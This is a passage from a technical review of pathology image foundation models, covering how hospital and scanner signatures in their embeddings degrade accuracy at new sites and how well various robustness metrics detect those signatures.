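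*Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology* (2026) shows how a loss of accuracy can partly be a calibration problem. It used UNI to predict how a laboratory had fixed the tissue. The model was right for 89 per cent of slides from its home hospital in Munich, which used a Leica scanner, and for 81 per cent of TCGA slides scanned on another Leica model. Accuracy fell to 56 per cent in Augsburg, which used a Philips scanner, and 50 per cent in Regensburg, which used a 3DHISTECH scanner. The AUROC was 0.72 in both cities, so the model could still partly tell the two types of fixation apart. Its F1 score in Regensburg was 0.66, about what a model would get by putting every slide in the same class if the two types were equally common. A new threshold might have recovered some of the lost accuracy. Because the hospital and the scanner changed together,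 the experiment can't separate their effects.

### Unfamiliar slides from a familiar hospital

Accuracy can drop sharply even within one hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* tested seven encoders on 2,770 tiles from its nine prostate slides, all from Radboud. The task was to recognise benign tissue and the Gleason patterns, which describe how abnormal a tumour's glands look. Each tile was labelled from its five nearest neighbours, taken either from the same slide or only from the other eight.

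| Encoder | Neighbours from the same slide | Neighbours from other slides | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow | 71.5% | 50.8% | 20.7 |
| Virchow2 | 71.8% | 47.2% | 24.6 |
| UNI | 76.7% | 51.9% | 24.8 |
| UNI2-h | 71.5% | 47.6% | 23.9 |
| Phikon | 74.6% | 47.7% | 26.9 |
| Phikon-v2 | 72.2% | 47.2% | 25.0 |
| HistoEncoder | 79.6% | 59.7% | 19.9 |

The six general-purpose encoders scored only 47 to 52 per cent on unfamiliar slides. Going by the published tile counts, a classifier that always answered "pattern 4" would average 46 per cent. The scores within a slide overstate the encoders' ability, because a classifier that merely recognised the slide and named its most common pattern would be right 55 per cent of the time.

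HistoEncoder was the most accurate encoder on unfamiliar slides. It has only about 85 million parameters but was trained entirely on prostate tissue. The slide could also be identified from its embeddings more often than from any other encoder's, at 90 per cent, so it seems to capture more detail about both the tumour and the individual specimen. However, it had the advantage of larger tiles, and nine slides are too few for a firm ranking.

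These gaps can't be attributed to technique alone, because each new slide also comes from a different patient with a different mix of tumour patterns.

### Adding slides from the new laboratory

A few local slides can restore much of the lost accuracy. Chai and colleagues added 121 slides from the multi-institution collection to the 835 in their training set. Accuracy on the outside test slides rose significantly for UNI2-h, CONCH v1.5, Path Foundation and ResNet-50. Virchow, TITAN and PRISM, which had lost the least accuracy, showed no significant change. In *Evaluating Computational Pathology Foundation Models for Prostate Cancer Grading under Distribution Shifts* (2024), models that graded prostate cancer also improved rapidly once the training data included a small share of slides from the second hospital, Karolinska.

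This trains the downstream model on another site's slides, but the encoder's features still reveal the site as before. A classifier trained on Karolinska's slides may be no more stable when Karolinska replaces its scanner. With the extra slides, UNI2-h, CONCH v1.5 and Path Foundation also became slightly less accurate on slides from the home site, the Royal National Orthopaedic Hospital.

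## Do the remaining shortcuts become harder to detect?

Hospital signatures have become harder to detect with some checks but not with others. On some datasets, votes among neighbouring tiles identify the hospital less often with newer encoders, but simple trained classifiers still identify it almost every time. A team that relies on maps, neighbour scores or average accuracy could therefore miss a signature that a simple classifier would find.

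### What would count as concealment

A hospital signature counts as hidden only if the embeddings look clean on maps, neighbour scores and average accuracy while the hospital can still be recovered from those same embeddings or used as a shortcut. To attribute this to scale, a researcher would also need to show that the gap between these results widens as encoders grow.

Pretraining rewards an encoder for matching views of tiles and includes none of the checks, so the encoder can't learn to evade them. But developers can produce a similar effect by accident if they keep whichever version of an encoder does best on a neighbour-based index. That version will tend to look good on the index even if the signature is as strong as ever by other measures. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* used this selection method.

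### A signature spread over many directions

In 2024, Kömen and colleagues investigated where the signature lies within an embedding. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction, or component, along which embeddings vary most, then the one that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. For lung cancers from five sites, they predicted the site from nearest neighbours using only the first few components. With UNI and Phikon, ten components worked almost as well as the whole embedding. Virchow and the older encoder CTransPath needed 20 to 30.

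Kömen and colleagues also tested the components one at a time. Many of the largest components separated the sites well. The signature was spread across components in a pattern that differed between encoders, and they concluded that the signature would be hard to isolate and remove.

A made-up example shows why a hospital signature spread across many numbers is hard to detect and remove. Suppose two hospitals differ by 0.4 standard deviations in each of 100 independent numbers. The best classifier that uses one of these numbers is right 58 per cent of the time, so someone who inspects them individually might dismiss them all. A classifier that uses all 100 is right 97.7 per cent of the time. Deleting 20 of the numbers lowers this only to 96 per cent. Deleting half of them lowers it to 92 per cent, and would probably also remove a lot of biological information.

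However, a spread-out signature isn't always hard to remove. In this example, the 100 small differences form a single direction, running from one hospital's average embedding to the other's. Subtracting this direction would leave a classifier with nothing to tell the hospitals apart. Removal is harder with real embeddings because the direction may also carry biological information, hospitals can differ in more than their averages, and each new hospital can add another direction.

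Stain normalisation removed only part of the signature. It improved tumour predictions by models trained on unbalanced data, but their accuracy stayed far below that of models trained on balanced data. When hospital and disease were perfectly correlated in the training data, predictions were worse than chance even after normalisation.

In 2024, the hospital signature was barely hidden, since it dominated some of the largest directions of variation. It was better hidden in Virchow, where neighbour votes and comparisons with site averages recovered less site information than they did from UNI, Prov-GigaPath or Phikon, but a linear probe still recovered it. Kömen and colleagues caution that their datasets were small and differed starkly between sites, so they did not assess subtler signatures.

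### Neighbours and classifiers disagree

Grisi and colleagues later tested 20 encoders by using neighbour votes to predict the hospital. The table shows some of their results alongside the accuracy of the linear classifiers that de Jong and colleagues trained on other TCGA tiles.

| Hospital identified by | Chance | Phikon → Phikon-v2 | UNI → UNI2-h | Virchow → Virchow2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour votes, lymph nodes | 50% | 100.0% → 99.9% | 99.9% → 98.6% | 94.4% → 95.7% |
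| Neighbour votes, TCGA | 25% | 78.6% → 77.9% | 70.7% → 73.4% | 65.3% → 58.9% |
| Neighbour votes, oesophageal cancer | 33% | 87.7% → 87.0% | 81.7% → 72.9% | 65.4% → 53.8% |
| Linear classifier, TCGA | 20% | 98.7% → 99.3% | 95.6% → 96.0% | 93.2% → 95.7% |

The Virchow pair comes closest to the pattern concealment predicts, because on TCGA its neighbour votes became less accurate while its linear classifier became slightly more accurate. On oesophageal cancer, the votes became less accurate in all three pairs, and also from H-optimus-0 to H-optimus-1. But on TCGA the votes became more accurate from UNI to UNI2-h, and on the lymph nodes they stayed close to perfect throughout.

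The comparison between methods is also imperfect because the two studies used different tiles and hospitals, and tiles from the same slide may have helped de Jong and colleagues' classifier. Running both methods on the same tiles, with whole slides held out, would show how much of the gap is due to the methods themselves.

### Why average accuracy can look clean

Even a perfectly readable signature may leave no trace in a model's accuracy, depending on how the researcher mixes the training and test slides. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, varied the training mixture to measure this. They controlled the association between hospital and diagnosis with Cramér's V,

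*V* = √[χ² / (*M* × min(*c* − 1, *h* − 1))]

where *M* is the number of training slides, *c* the number of diagnoses and *h* the number of hospitals. The statistic χ² adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over every combination of diagnosis and hospital, taking as expected the count that would occur if the two were unrelated. *V* is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when the hospital determines the diagnosis.

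If two diagnoses are equally common and two hospitals are equally represented, *V* is 0.5 when three-quarters of the slides follow the pattern "tumour from A, healthy from B". *V* was 0.67 in the lymph-node mixture that Kömen and colleagues used, where a rule based on the hospital alone was right 83 per cent of the time.

Suppose a model trained at *V* = 0.5 is right for 95 per cent of slides that follow the pattern and 65 per cent of those that break it. On new slides with the same mixture, it would score 87.5 per cent, higher than a second model that ignores the hospital and is right for 85 per cent of every group. On a balanced test set, the first model would score only 80 per cent, while the second would still score 85. Even then, the average would hide the first model's 30-point gap between the two kinds of slide, which would show up in its accuracy for each combination of hospital and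 diagnosis.

Balancing the training slides as well removes the dependence from the results, because the model then has no shortcut to learn. Good accuracy in such a test doesn't show how the same encoder would behave with a hospital's usual, unbalanced data.

Carretero and colleagues therefore kept the test slides uncorrelated and raised *V* in the training slides from 0 to 1 in five steps, without changing the number of slides. They tested six encoders on four tasks, each with two diagnoses and two hospitals. To turn tile embeddings into a prediction for the slide, they used either ABMIL, which gives each tile an attention weight and averages them, or TransMIL, which also lets information pass between tiles. Their summary score is the average height of the curve,

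AUCC = ∫₀¹ BACC(*V*) d*V*

where BACC is balanced accuracy. Guessing scores 50 and a perfect model scores 100.

| Encoder | Skin, ABMIL | Lymph nodes, ABMIL | Breast, ABMIL | Lung, ABMIL | Average, ABMIL | Average, TransMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 88.4 | 79.1 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 85.0 | 81.4 |
| KEEP | 82.0 | 54.8 | 85.7 | 83.4 | 76.4 | 78.8 |
| Virchow2 | 88.6 | 65.5 | 66.6 | 68.0 | 72.2 | 70.5 |
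| UNI2-h | 87.6 | 63.6 | 67.2 | 69.1 | 71.9 | 70.3 |
| H-optimus-1 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 65.2 | 67.4 | 67.7 | 67.0 |
| Kaiko | 82.8 | 61.6 | 61.7 | 63.0 | 67.3 | 65.3 |

Accuracy fell as the correlation rose for every encoder and dataset. CONCH and KEEP, the two vision-language encoders, did far better than the others on the breast and lung cancers, but KEEP did very poorly on the lymph nodes. AUCC doesn't distinguish a model that starts badly from one that deteriorates, so KEEP may simply have been bad at finding metastases. ABMIL did better than TransMIL for every encoder except KEEP, but only by 1.2 points on average, so the choice of encoder mattered much more.

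A good robustness score on a public benchmark would not have revealed this problem. On PathoROB, H-optimus-1 has a higher average index than UNI2-h, yet it did worse here on all four tasks with ABMIL. The index did point to the problem when Carretero and colleagues calculated it on their own slides, where H-optimus-1 came second to last, just ahead of Kaiko.

They also tried to remove the signature with ComBat, a method from gene-activity research that aligns the average and spread of each number across hospitals. AUCC fell in 34 of 48 combinations of encoder, aggregation method and dataset, and the average change over all 48 was a drop of 0.6 points. ComBat helped in most of the lymph-node comparisons, where CONCH with TransMIL gained 7.8 points, but it made 11 of the 12 breast-cancer results worse. When hospital and diagnosis are closely linked, such a correction can easily remove differences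 between diagnoses along with differences between hospitals. The experiments covered only two-hospital problems and small training sets, so the method may work better on larger collections.

### A margin for every tile

The robustness index pools its counts over all tiles, so a good score can coexist with a group of tiles whose neighbours mostly follow the hospital. Grisi and colleagues' distance margin, which they call CRoMa, gives each tile its own score. As described earlier, it compares a tile's distance to the same tissue from other hospitals with its distance to different tissue from its own. A tile with margin *m* is

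(1 + *m*) / (1 − *m*)

times as far from the different tissue as from the same tissue. On the lymph nodes, Virchow2's median of 0.20 means 1.5 times as far. Hibou-L's median of −0.44 means only 0.39 times as far, so different tissue from the tile's own hospital is much closer. Because only this ratio counts, an encoder gains nothing by placing all its embeddings further apart.

The median margin was positive for 13 of the 20 encoders on the lymph nodes, 19 on TCGA and all 20 on oesophageal cancer. But in the worst tenth of tiles, the average margin was negative for every encoder on every dataset. Virchow2 and CONCH both had a median of 0.20 on the lymph nodes, but the hospital mattered at least as much as the tissue for 13 per cent of Virchow2's tiles and 23 per cent of CONCH's. Nobody has shown whether such tiles come mainly from particular patients or kinds of tumour, which would determine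 how much they matter to a clinic.

CRoMa is mainly useful for showing failures that an average hides, and it adds little when ranking encoders. On the lymph nodes, its medians had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the index and −0.94 with the accuracy of predicting the hospital by a vote among neighbours. It also predicted how much accuracy encoders would lose to an artificial shortcut, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 on familiar hospitals. These fell to between 0.64 and 0.85 on unfamiliar hospitals, as other differences between hospitals also had an effect.

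Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), on their software page *croma*, have since ranked 25 pathology encoders. The leader is Mascaret, the name that *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* gives to its fine-tuned version of Midnight-12k. A comparison with the original encoder shows how misleading a median can be:

| | Lymph nodes | TCGA | Oesophageal cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
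| Median margin, Midnight-12k → Mascaret | 0.11 → 0.29 | 0.40 → 0.27 | 0.58 → 0.51 |
| Worst tenth, Midnight-12k → Mascaret | −0.35 → −0.02 | −0.21 → −0.11 | −0.08 → 0.01 |

On two of the three datasets, fine-tuning lowered the margin of the typical tile but greatly raised the margins of the worst ones. On oesophageal cancer, the worst tenth of tiles now has a slightly positive average margin, which none of the original 20 encoders achieved.

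### Scores near the top of the index

The index separates the best encoders poorly on easy datasets. On oesophageal cancer, eight of the 20 encoders in Grisi and colleagues' study scored between 0.935 and 0.960. Midnight-12k and H-optimus-1 scored almost the same, at 0.943 and 0.940, but their median margins were 0.58 and 0.26. For a typical tile, this means that different tissue from the same hospital was 3.8 times as far away as the same tissue from another hospital with Midnight-12k, and 1.7 times as far with H-optimus-1. However, H-optimus-1 did less badly on its worst tenth of tiles, so the larger median doesn't make Midnight-12k the safer choice.

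Encoders with similarly high scores can also differ greatly in how well they reveal a tile's hospital. GenBio-PathFM scored 0.960 and UNI2-h scored 0.916 on this dataset, while neighbour votes identified the hospital for 54 per cent of GenBio-PathFM's tiles and 73 per cent of UNI2-h's. Encoders still differ widely on the lymph nodes.

Fine-tuning brings encoders closer to the index's ceiling. The four encoders that reached 0.91 after training on matched scans differed less from one another than repeated runs of the same encoder did. Virchow scored slightly lower, at 0.89, but it matched tissue across stains in 93 per cent of cases, compared with 88 to 92 per cent for the other four. Once encoders reach this level, ranking them by the index is little help in predicting which will handle a new stain best.

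The highest attainable score also depends on how hard the tissue is to classify. Take two tissue classes and two hospitals in equal numbers, and an embedding with no hospital information at all. If a fraction *p* of a tile's neighbours share its class, half of those come from the other hospital, and half of the remaining neighbours come from its own. The index is then

(*p*/2) / [*p*/2 + (1 − *p*)/2] = *p*

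An encoder that had completely removed the hospital signature would score only 0.88 on the index if 88 per cent of neighbours shared a tile's class. Another encoder could also score 0.88 by separating tissue classes better while keeping a weak hospital signature. The index can't distinguish these cases, so a score just below 1 isn't evidence of either removal or concealment.

### The signature is still easy to find

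The strongest reason to doubt that larger encoders hide hospital signatures is that the signatures are easy to detect. On the lymph nodes, a single-layer classifier or a simple vote among neighbours identified the hospital for the great majority of tiles, whichever encoder produced the embeddings. Since standard tests find the signature this often, it is more likely to be missed because no one tests for it than because the encoder hides it.

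Rescanning the same slides also exposes the problem. In a bowel-cancer study by Henriksen and colleagues, a classifier identified the scanner almost perfectly, and the prognoses were unstable.

A hospital signature would be truly hidden only if a linear probe also failed to detect it, which is possible in principle. Suppose two numbers in an embedding rise and fall together at one hospital but move in opposite directions at another, and each number has the same average and spread at both. A linear probe could do no better than chance, and ComBat would have nothing to correct, but a small neural network could learn the pattern and use it as a shortcut. Researchers have little reason to look for such subtle patterns in current encoders, because the linear probe still works. Fine-tuned encoders are more likely to need such tests because their neighbour scores look far cleaner than before, starting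 with the linear probe that both fine-tuning studies left out.

### What outsiders cannot check

All of these tests except rescanning work only if someone recorded the site. CRoMa, for example, can measure the influence of a labelled hospital or scanner but can't discover an unlabelled one. A hospital label also combines the effects of staining, scanning and fixation, so the hospital signal could be weak even if a particular batch of dye leaves a strong one.

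Public site labels can also mislead. *Contrastive fine-tuning* points out that each TCGA site code stands for one combination of institution and cancer type. A classifier could therefore predict many codes by recognising the cancer. An auditor has to merge each institution's codes, then compare institutions that supplied the same cancers.

Developers keep much of the rest private. Grisi and colleagues list nine of their 20 encoders as trained on proprietary collections, and note that the developers of others disclose their training data only in part. Outsiders can still test such an encoder if its weights are public, but they can't tell whether its training data included slides from the test hospitals or trace a signature to the slides that caused it.

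Private weights are a greater obstacle. The developers of the undisclosed fine-tuning recipe reported results for ten encoders but released only Mascaret and Phaet (a version of Phikon-v2). *Contrastive fine-tuning*, which presents a rival method, objects that nobody else can reproduce the recipe, audit it or apply it to the other eight. Because Mascaret was released, Grisi and colleagues could test it themselves, and they largely confirmed its robustness. Developers who won't publish their weights could still process an auditor's slides and return the embeddings, since the *croma* software needs only embeddings and labels, but the auditor would have to trust that the embeddings came from the model in use.

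Slide-level encoders, which turn a whole slide into one embedding, have had much less scrutiny. Grisi and colleagues tested four of them on 1,000 prostate biopsies, split equally between Radboud and Karolinska and between cancer and benign tissue. A vote among nearest neighbours identified the hospital for 98.7 to 100 per cent of slides. Only PRISM had a positive median margin, at 0.26. Its robustness index of 0.28 suggests the opposite, but only 10 per cent of slides contributed to that figure.

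TITAN is the clearest example of why a well-mixed map of one set of slides cannot be relied on for another. Its embeddings looked well mixed on Chai and colleagues' map of soft-tissue tumours. But on the prostate biopsies, neighbour votes identified the hospital for every slide, and the hospital mattered at least as much as the diagnosis for 90 per cent of them. The biopsies came from different patients in two countries, so the hospitals differed in more than staining and scanning.

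A low starting accuracy can make a slide-level encoder look stable, too. Grisi and colleagues trained classifiers on increasingly correlated slides from the two hospitals and tested them on biopsies from elsewhere. With Prov-GigaPath's slide-level encoder, balanced accuracy was only 54.8 per cent before they introduced any correlation, and it then fell by an average of 1.2 per cent of that value. Guessing would score 50 per cent, so accuracy could fall by only 4.8 percentage points before reaching chance. As a share of the accuracy above chance, the average loss was 10.7 per cent.
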